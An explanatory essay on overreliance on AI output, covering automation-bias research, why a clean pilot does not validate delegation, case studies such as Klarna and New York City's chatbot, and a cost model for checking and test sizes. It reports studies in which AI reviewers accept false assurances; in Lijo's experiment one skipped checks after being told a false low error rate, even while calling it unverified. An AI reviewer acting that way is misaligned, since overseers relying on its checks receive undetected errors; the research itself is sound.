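# Overreliance on AI output, and why a passed test does not validate delegated work

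## What it means to rely too much on AI output

Overreliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong, or giving an AI system a task it should not have. Psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots and control-room operators for decades before organisations began delegating reading, writing and programming to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request.

At a hypothetical insurer, claims staff spend most of the day reading files. A manager tries out an AI system that turns each claim file into a one-page summary. She picks forty recent files, reads every summary against its file, finds nothing wrong and tells the board so. From the next month, the system summarises all 3,000 claims the insurer receives each month, and staff settle them from the summaries alone. Six months later, a customer appeals against a refusal. The summary of that file left out a scanned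 letter from a doctor, and the manager finds dozens more summaries in the archive with the same gap. Two members of staff had been spot-checking summaries the whole time and had passed every one they checked.

The manager delegated a task, meaning she gave it to an AI system so that others could use the output without a person redoing the work. Her forty files were a test, which here means any limited trial whose result people use to decide whether to delegate. Vendor demonstrations, benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions) and the automatic checks that programmers run on new code are also tests in this sense. The two spot-checkers were reviewers, and each defective summary they missed was an escaped error.

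The staff who refused claims on the strength of incomplete summaries overrelied on the system. So did the manager, if the system was never fit to handle files containing scanned letters. One clerk ignored the summaries and read every file in full, including hundreds of short typed claims that the system had summarised well. That is underreliance, the rejecting or redoing of AI output that was good enough to use. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), underreliance gets less study than overreliance and can do as much harm. It seldom causes a scandal, but it adds to the wage bill.

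Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the same two-part definition of overreliance, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives it as the typical one. One part can apply without the other. Suppose a firm delegates a task knowing that one output in ten thousand will contain a mistake that the task's owner would send back. The firm will occasionally use a wrong output, and each time it will meet the definition of overreliance, yet checking all ten thousand outputs could easily cost more than the mistake. A person might also accept everything from a system that happens to be accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as mere compliance, because the results look good but the person has shown no ability to tell right advice from wrong. For someone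 who has to answer for a whole department, unsuitable delegation is a bigger worry than a single accepted mistake, because it goes on producing mistakes until somebody stops it.

### Reliance, trust and two kinds of error

Relying on a system is different from trusting it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In their account, trust inclines people to rely on a machine, but circumstances can interfere. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust much. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on a system, and a clerk with sixty claims to settle by Friday may use AI summaries despite thinking little of them. Surveying staff about their confidence in a new tool therefore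 does not measure overreliance.

Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error when the machine is wrong. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, a clerk might refuse a claim because an AI summary wrongly lists the policy as lapsed. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours.

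Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at 81 or 82% when it was 94%, yet still followed it against gauges they knew to be right. The aided group nonetheless handled more of the 100 events correctly (88.67 against 83.68), which is the argument for having an aid.

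*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct drug alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system doesn't help much on its own. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that language models auditing code for security flaws accept a false assurance that the code is safe more readily than a false warning that it is flawed.

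### A test is not a validation

The manager truthfully told the board that the system had summarised forty files without a mistake. The board took this to mean that the system would summarise the next 3,000 equally well, but she had no evidence for that.

Validation means establishing that a system does the intended job, in the intended setting, well enough for its use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition, which requires objective evidence about "a specific intended use or application". The NIST document also says test sets should represent the conditions of expected use. On this view, a system can be valid only for a particular use. Exam designers had come to think the same way about tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity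 belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it, not to the test itself.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a 2016 study in which an AI system's grades on past cases agreed closely with a standard set by ophthalmologists. That is good evidence of how well the system grades images. Whether it can guide referrals in a particular clinic also depends on the clinic's patients and image quality, and on clinical context that the system never receives.

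When people move from testing a system to rolling it out, they assume that its later output is sound because it passed, though they seldom write this assumption down. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes benchmark scores becoming the de facto justification for deployment, and uses the term "evaluation deception" for narrow results that people read as evidence of broader safety. The term is unfortunate because this can happen without anyone lying. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same fault, in which someone makes an accurate measurement for one purpose and someone else reads it as evidence for a different claim.

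The assumption fails in four ways:

- The test has too few cases: a system that botches one summary in fifty will get through forty without a mistake about 45% of the time.
- It has the wrong cases, as when all forty files contain only typed pages and the scanned letters come later.
- Something changes after the test, perhaps because the supplier replaces the model or customers start sending photographs of documents.
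- Reviewers miss the errors that remain.

When none of these applies, a pass is good evidence. A test on several thousand files picked at random from the real intake is close to a validation, as long as the model and the claims stay the same.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the difference between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, and the warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have had no reason to choose the more reliable ones.

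### What older research on automation found

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch for trouble. Designers tended to regard the operator as unreliable, yet left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and operators stop monitoring well once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice.

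Bainbridge also argued that if a firm installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for certain decisions, it cannot sensibly ask a human, however attentive, which of those decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". She concluded more generally that the more advanced the system, the more may depend on its human operator. This is a problem for an organisation whose pilot went well, because a long run without errors makes reviewers stop looking.

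In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that later researchers kept. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. If a fault is very rare, most alarms will be false even from a good detector, and people learn to ignore them. Abuse is when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how people will then perform. It encourages both misuse and disuse. The term fits the insurer's manager fairly well, who reduced the claims staff's job to reading summaries without asking what they would stop noticing.

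*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies Bainbridge had described three decades earlier remained, even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### What generative systems change

We only partly know how far these findings apply to generative AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) warns that the features of generative systems could limit what studies of conventional tools can teach us about them.

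Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but language models usually make their mistakes in fluent prose. A fabricated source, meaning a reference, quotation or case that an AI system invented and presented as real, is written as confidently as a genuine one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that readers can mistake polished writing for reliable writing.

The output is also open-ended. Older decision aids gave a single recommendation that a person accepted or rejected, so experimenters could count acceptances. A ten-sentence summary may contain one wrong sentence, and a reader may rewrite half the summary but keep that sentence. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that researchers should treat reliance on generative AI as a range of different behaviours and stop trying to match the amount of reliance to the system's accuracy. This is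 persuasive for essays and personal advice, where there may be no right answer. But delegated work usually has an owner who can say which outputs to send back, so reliance on it can still be compared with the system's accuracy.

AI systems also have uneven abilities, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task. Specific weaknesses like these go out of date quickly, but the problem unevenness poses for testing lasts longer. When a human colleague succeeds at something hard, that is decent evidence that they can do easier work of the same sort, but an AI system's success is much weaker evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict a model's performance in one area from its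 successes and failures in another.

Language models do not reliably indicate uncertainty. Reliable confidence scores are harder to compute for them than for earlier predictive systems, and their answers sound confident by default, partly because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. A reviewer therefore cannot safely check only the outputs that sound uncertain.

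Better models make fewer errors, and some of these weaknesses may shrink. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that checking still gets harder, because more convincing output makes the mistakes in it more difficult to detect.

### How many cases are on record

Nobody knows how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave three language models the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents, with identical instructions, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three models labelled it that way. This left 147 cases, or 11%. The count covers 2015 to 2025 and all kinds of AI, not only chatbots.

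The labelling was itself delegated to models, and the researchers tested it. One researcher labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes, and the two sets of labels agreed on 78. The published scores imply that the models marked 37 incidents as overreliance, and that the researcher agreed with 26 of those and found another 11 among the remaining 63. If those proportions held across the whole database, about 44 of the 147 cases labelled as overreliance would drop out and some 200 others would be added, roughly doubling the total. One coder and 100 incidents are not enough to settle the figure, and the paper's account of the sample is inconsistent, since it describes half the incidents as carrying the overreliance label while the results give 37%. The researchers consider the labels good enough for describing trends and want more validation before anyone makes stronger claims.

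Even if every label were correct, the count would not be a rate. The database includes only what somebody noticed and reported. It omits errors that nobody traced back to an AI system and all the times people used AI output without harm. Without figures for these, the count cannot show how risky a given delegation is, or whether overreliance is growing faster than the use of AI. The database also captures little underreliance, because a clerk who rereads every file creates no incident to report.

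## How organisations decide to hand work over

Most organisations delegate a task in stages. They usually watch a demonstration, run a pilot, widen the pilot and then roll the system out, and somebody approves each new step because the last one went well. The approvers tend to get further from the output with each step.

In a demonstration, the supplier chooses the examples. Managers at the hypothetical insurer would see a handful of good summaries and learn how quickly the system works. They could not count the mistakes, because they have not read the files.

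During a pilot, a small group of staff, often volunteers who like the tool, use it on real work for a few weeks. This is the best chance to find errors, because they have both the output and the source. But they usually report to management how much time they saved and whether they want to keep the tool. The insurer's manager did look for errors, but in only forty files.

A wider pilot covers whole departments, and senior managers track it on a dashboard that shows active users, documents processed and hours saved. By the rollout, the board sees a business case with one figure for the annual saving, and it learns about errors only if customers complain strongly enough.

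An organisation can decide to hand work over to AI without an independent audit. In such an audit, somebody who neither built nor bought the system takes a random sample of its outputs, redoes the work from the original material and counts the system's mistakes. Audits are dull and take up skilled staff's time, but speed, satisfaction and adoption can all look excellent while the error rate is high. Clerks get faster when they stop reading files, and a shopkeeper who gets a quick, friendly, wrong answer about the law may well rate it highly.

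### How teams evaluate the agents they deploy

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how teams build and check agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on files or other systems. They surveyed 306 practitioners, focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments.

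Most teams wanted to save time. About 80% cited higher productivity as a reason for building an agent and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, while 12% cited reducing risk. Interviewed teams commonly measured success by comparing how long a job took with and without the agent. In the survey, only 39% compared their agent with existing software or people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests.

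Instead, they mostly depend on people. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of teams rely on human evaluation and that 68% of agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% is 23 teams, and 60 answered the one about steps. The paper's abstract says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so their answers show only that those teams use it. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

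Even so, these teams don't seem to trust their agents very far, which is to their credit. Many try an agent on their own employees first, or limit it to reading data and drafting reports for an engineer. These safeguards depend heavily on the reviewers, however, and having reviewers doesn't show how many errors they catch. Some teams did something closer to an audit. They had a second AI system score its confidence in each response, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

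Some mistakes also take longer to discover than others. A programming agent gets feedback within minutes, when the code runs or fails. One team whose agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. A four-week pilot of a system like that could end before the team learned of the first mistake.

### How a pilot turns into a commitment

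A pilot is supposed to leave the organisation free to say no, but several things can take that freedom away before anyone has the results.

An organisation may already have included the expected saving from AI in its budget. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its customer service chatbot would save $40 million. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that this was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers that year and what it now expected to spend. There is nothing improper about that calculation, but once a company has cut next year's budget by the expected saving, a manager who reports that the system isn't good enough is also reporting a budget shortfall.

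Usage targets affect staff in a similar way. If a department has to show that 80% of its clerks use the summaries, a clerk who goes back to reading files makes the department look bad, even if they have spotted a real problem. The adoption figure then shows that people are following an instruction, but managers may still take it as a sign that the tool is useful.

Competition matters too. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. This suggests that many of these pilots did little to inform the decision to go ahead, although a project can produce accurate output and still disappoint financially.

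Cutting staff before the result is known is probably the hardest of these to undo. The organisation loses the people who could take the work back, and with nobody doing the job the old way, it has nothing to compare the AI's work against.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

Checks also disappear after the rollout, usually without anyone explicitly deciding to remove them. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, gave the classic account of how this happens in her 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several early flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. After each safe return, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and that judgement became the standard for the next flight. In January 1986 a joint failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called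 the process the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the people involved followed their procedures and were not reckless, but their idea of what was normal had changed.

The drift could happen even more easily with AI output. Suppose that one in fifty of the insurer's summaries is defective and that staff catch every defect in the files they check. If they check all 3,000 summaries in the first month, they will find about 60 bad ones. If they later cut back to 30 a month, they will find no defects in more than half of the months. The record gets cleaner because staff are checking less, and a clean record is the usual argument for cutting checks further. The shuttle engineers could examine damaged rings after a flight, but the insurer has no evidence of a defect in an unread summary until a customer appeals.

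Survey evidence suggests that unchecked use of AI output is common. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. According to The New Times, 66% reported relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure counts people, not outputs, so it includes anyone who did this even once on a trivial task. The second excludes people who never discovered their mistakes. Neither figure is an error rate, but employers probably shouldn't assume that staff will check output just because a policy tells them to.

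### Four decisions compared

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in 2025. At the end of July it announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles because, according to ITPro, the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying in TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. On 21 August the bank backed down. It told the Cootamundra Herald that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It also apologised to the staff.

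Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a bot might take 2,000 calls a week off the staff while the total number of calls grows by more than that. The bank seems to have measured what the bot did, but the decision depended on how much work would be left for people. A fall in calls also doesn't show that callers got what they needed, since some people give up.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time workers and handling two-thirds of customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. He said the key metric was making fewer mistakes than people do, which is the right thing to measure, but he gave no figure for it.

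In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", that the result was lower quality, and that Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person. Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers, and he later said, in an interview covered by CX Dive, that the suppliers' agents moved to other work and nobody lost a job. The common account, in which Klarna sacked 700 people for a chatbot and had to hire them back, is wrong. The new scheme for hiring agents directly had two people in it when Ivanova wrote about it, and the chatbot handled two-thirds of inquiries throughout.

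By November 2025 Klarna said that its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, had saved $60 million, and still matched human agents on customer satisfaction. CX Dive (2025) reported that Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The saving and the higher cost can both be right, because the cost rose by 19% while the number of active users rose by 32%. The satisfaction comparison is harder to accept, because chatbots tend to get the simple questions and people get the difficult ones. Equal scores therefore don't show that the chatbot would do as well on the same questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't deal with more complicated questions. A company can easily miss such problems if it looks only at the average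 across all chats.

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about city rules. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the project, later said that the question in every conversation with city officials had been "How do we get to yes?" In March 2024 the commissioner for small business services said that the chatbot had "garnered trust". That same month, reporters found it telling businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York (THE CITY, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still told a reporter that it was suitable for professional business advice.

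The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that the city had little evidence of how it had tested its chatbot. When asked, the technology office produced a one-page summary of a 2023 test, without enough detail for auditors to see whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office also said that the chatbot was over 95% accurate every week, but it had calculated this by dividing by the number of prompts the system recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%.

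The two sides disagreed about customer feedback in much the same way. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, the share of ratings. The office preferred about 2.25%, roughly the share of all questions, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors were right to object, although people who rate a chatbot aren't a typical group either. Both sides would have learned more by having someone who knows the city's rules check a few hundred randomly chosen answers.

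Two years after the chatbot's launch, officials told the auditors that they had no plans to take it out of beta testing. They had expanded it in March 2025 to cover general city services. A permanent beta lets the public use a system as if it were finished, without anyone having to define what would count as failure. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

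Alaska's courts wanted a chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the project was planned to take three months but was still unreleased after more than 15. The team wrote 91 questions to test the chatbot, AVA, and had people judge its answers. Every model they tried sometimes went beyond the court documents it was supposed to rely on. For example, when asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though Alaska has no law school.

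Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, had hoped that AVA would match the help staff give people in person. The team gave up that goal because they were not confident enough in its answers, and released a more modest version in January 2026. Of the four organisations, the court system is the one whose tests most clearly changed what it decided to delegate.

Although the project took more than a year, it ended up with a small test. Grading 91 answers by hand took so long that the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. They chose some that AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some they expected people to ask often. These are sensible questions for spotting old faults when they return, but they are weak evidence of how AVA will handle a question nobody has thought of, particularly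 after the developer had spent months adjusting AVA in response to the original list.

### What waiting costs

Marz would not generally advise organisations to wait longer, as these cases might suggest. She told NBC News that on other technology projects she jokes with her staff that they would never release anything if they expected perfection, and that they should put out a basic version and improve it. She made an exception for AVA because a family acting on a wrong answer could suffer real harm. But while the team kept testing, Alaskans had no chatbot, and some of them presumably filled in the wrong form on their own.

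The human work that an AI system would replace also contains errors. When CBS News asked Siemiatkowski about inaccurate answers, he replied that people make mistakes too, sometimes because they lack training or aren't paying attention. He is correct, though this reply can also be a way of dodging the question. The students in Skitka's flight simulation did better overall with a faulty aid than without one. An organisation that compares AI output with perfection instead of last year's human output will turn down systems that would have reduced its total mistakes.

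Delaying a handover also wastes staff time. Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that agents that take minutes over a task still work about ten times as fast as people, which matters most where an organisation is short of staff. If a clinic puts off using an agent for insurance paperwork, its clinicians have to keep doing that paperwork. Needless checking wastes time after the rollout too, since a reviewer who rereads every routine document in full uses up most of the time the system saved.

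If each summary saves the insurer's staff ten minutes, summarising 3,000 claims a month would save 500 hours. Extending the pilot by six months, with clerks still reading every file, would forgo 3,000 hours of savings, while auditing 600 randomly chosen files at twenty minutes each would take 200 hours. If the insurer spent the extra six months collecting more satisfaction scores, it would lose those savings and still not know its error rate.

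## Setting an acceptable error rate and sizing the test

Knowing its error rate helps the insurer only if it also knows what rate it can accept, which depends on how much harm a mistake does. A clumsy sentence in a summary does almost no harm, but a missing doctor's letter can lead to a wrongful refusal, an appeal, a second decision and an apology. The people who deal with these consequences are often not the people who skipped the check.

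Most organisations have to work out an acceptable error rate for themselves, but occasionally the law sets one. Under a 2025 US law, a state will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of its food assistance benefits if its overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of all benefits (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple method based on the minutes people spend. An AI system writes a draft, which contains an error with probability q. A person checks the draft for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes k minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes. An error that nobody finds takes up c minutes later, counting everyone's time.

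The mathematics comes from search theory, which US Navy analysts developed in the 1940s. Someone who looks steadily, without knowing where the error is, finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the number of minutes it takes to find 63% of errors. Doubling that time raises the share to 86%, so each extra minute of looking adds less than the one before.

Because the first minute is the most productive, checking is worth starting only if that minute pays for itself. It finds an error with a probability of roughly q/k, and each find saves c − R minutes, since a repair now replaces a bigger cost later. A minute of checking therefore saves about q(c − R)/k minutes, which is more than the minute it costs only if

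q > k / (c − R)

Lijo's example sets k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. Someone should check the drafts if more than one in 118 is wrong, but below that rate checking takes more time than it saves. If an escaped error takes only an hour to undo, the threshold rises to 10%. The same system can therefore be accurate enough to use unchecked in one department but not in another.

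Above the threshold, the best checking time is k × ln(q / threshold). That comes to 4.3 minutes per draft when 2% of drafts are wrong and 12.3 minutes when 10% are.

Suppose these figures apply to the insurer and 2% of its 3,000 monthly summaries are defective. With no checking, the 60 bad summaries would create 600 hours of extra work a month, more than the 500 hours that the summaries save. If staff checked each summary for 4.3 minutes, they would spend 215 hours on checking and 6 on repairs, and still miss about 25 errors, which would create another 254 hours of work. The total would be 475 hours, so the insurer would save only 25 hours a month compared with having clerks read the files. The clerks presumably missed an occasional letter too, which would make the comparison more favorable to the AI system.

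The calculation assumes that:

- a draft has at most one error that matters
- the chance of finding it follows the search formula
- repairs are sound and there are no false alarms
- the checker decides in advance how long to spend
- the checker knows the error rate and counts costs that fall on other people.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. Checking takes time from a clerk who already has a backlog, while the appeals team has to deal with the errors, so the clerk will tend to check less than they should according to the formula.

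Lijo also tested what happens when some of the other assumptions fail. With differently shaped search curves, the formula for checking time no longer holds, but people who overrate a system still check no more than they should and let through at least as many errors. If checkers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate is a little below the threshold (0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong, 0.60% when 30% are). Some checks are all or nothing. If the only useful check of a summary is to compare it with the whole file, which takes 20 minutes and finds every error, those 20 minutes replace k in the formula and the threshold becomes 3.4%.

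### Better models and misplaced trust

Buying a better model may not reduce complaints. A checker who knows the error rate stops once the chance that an error remains has fallen to the threshold. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, that checker's time falls from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Fewer errors go out only once the model's own error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops altogether.

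Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. Halving k from 5 minutes to 2.5 halves both the threshold and the number of missed errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated a version of this for food assistance, in which an AI system points reviewers to specific discrepancies in a case. Using a risk score alone to choose cases for review cost about seven times as much as combining the score with these pointers. But Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one flagged discrepancy takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case unaided takes ten minutes and does so 50% of the time. The simulation therefore estimates how much good pointers would be worth, but doesn't test whether today's systems can supply them.

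The time lost to overtrust is easy to miss because checking looks faster. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the checker believes only 1% are. They will spend less than a minute on each draft instead of twelve, and 8.5% of drafts will go out wrong instead of 0.85%. The checker saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. In general, a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking. Overestimating it by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes, so when in doubt it is better to be too suspicious.

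Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked financial briefs containing nine figures each, some with a deliberately planted error, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When told the true error rate, the reviewer mostly acted on that calculation. It looked up either no lines or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

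Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of them wrong, and told it the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it had the true rate for the same drafts, no brief went out with a wrong figure. By the figures in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

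The experiment tested one AI reviewer, with its costs written into its instructions, and no people. It could not test whether escaped errors stay constant as models improve, because nine lookups found every planted error. It is still a useful warning for anyone who uses one AI system to review another. The reviewer was competent, since it corrected every wrong figure its lookups exposed, yet a reassuring sentence about the drafter was enough to stop it from catching errors.

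### How many clean results a test needs

People have to estimate a system's error rate on their own work from a test. Suppose a test of n drafts finds no errors. If the drafts are independent random picks from the real work and the true error rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n. The tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

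After fifty clean drafts, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or about 580 bad outputs in 10,000. For the insurer, whose manager checked forty summaries, it could be as high as 7.2%, which would mean more than 200 defective summaries a month. The table lists this upper bound for several test sizes. It also shows how much checking time an error rate that high would justify at Lijo's example costs.

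| Drafts tested, all clean | Upper bound on error rate | Bad outputs per 10,000 at that rate | Checking justified per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 720 | 10.7 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 | 6.2 minutes |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 | 2.8 minutes |
| 352 | 0.85% | 85 | none |

After a clean pilot of 50 drafts, it is still worth spending about ten minutes checking each later draft, although many managers would stop checking at that point. It takes 352 clean drafts to show that checking is unnecessary.

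The bound is a worst case, so the true error rate may be lower. If it is 0.5%, ten minutes of checking wastes about 7 minutes per draft, or 355 hours a month for the insurer. Skipping the checks when the true rate is 5.8% loses about 20 minutes per draft, or nearly 1,000 hours a month. Planning for the worst case is therefore sensible at first, but it wastes a lot of time if the system turns out to be good. Auditing 352 files at 20 minutes each would take 117 hours, much less than either mistake would waste in a month.

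A good system can still fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 70% chance. The insurer can reach the same conclusion despite an error, but it needs about 560 drafts if there is one error, or 740 if there are two. It must choose its rule before seeing any results, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding files until the system passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

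A low enough error rate can justify dropping a check. Lijo had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 140 of the financial briefs, and an audit found no mistakes. That puts the upper bound on Haiku's error rate at 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worth its cost. An AI reviewer that had no information about the drafter still looked up every line in 20 of the drafts and corrected nothing. Using Haiku plus the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

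### What makes a small test look better than it is

These figures assume that the test cases resemble the later work, and making sure they do is a large problem in itself. Even with representative cases, several common habits make a test look stronger than it is.

An organisation that runs several pilots and keeps the best can overestimate how reliable the winner is. Suppose that five suppliers' systems each get 2% of drafts wrong. Each has a 36% chance of producing fifty drafts without an error, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. Lijo simulated 200 kinds of task, on each of which a system was right exactly 80% of the time, and labelled a task "reliable" if at least nine of ten drafts passed. Over a third of the tasks earned the label, and their apparent reliability was 93%. To avoid this error, the organisation can choose the winner on one set of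 cases and measure its reliability on another. A team that adjusts its system to the test cases, as the developer of Alaska's court chatbot did, also needs to measure it on a separate set.

Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If fifty summaries come from five brokers who each use one template, the system may handle all ten of a broker's files correctly for the same reason. In the extreme case, the test contains only five independent results, and the upper bound on the error rate is 45% instead of 5.8%. Lijo's 140 clean briefs have this weakness, since they cover only 20 sets of company filings. Repeated runs of the same case don't count as separate cases either.

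Running the same file repeatedly shows whether the system gives the same answer each time. If the system normally processes each file once, the insurer will learn more about its average error rate from new files than from repeats. Repeats are still useful because two customers with identical claims should get identical decisions, and because a supplier can easily show a board one successful run of a system that fails on the next.

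In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up against two standards, using document work typical of financial firms. The first standard required one completely correct run on one case, and 57 combinations met it. Only 32 also met the second, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and three repeats, identical answers each time, genuine citations and useful confidence scores. Most of the 25 that met only the first standard had accuracy problems, but three failed the second only because their answers changed between runs. The test was small and used mostly artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones.

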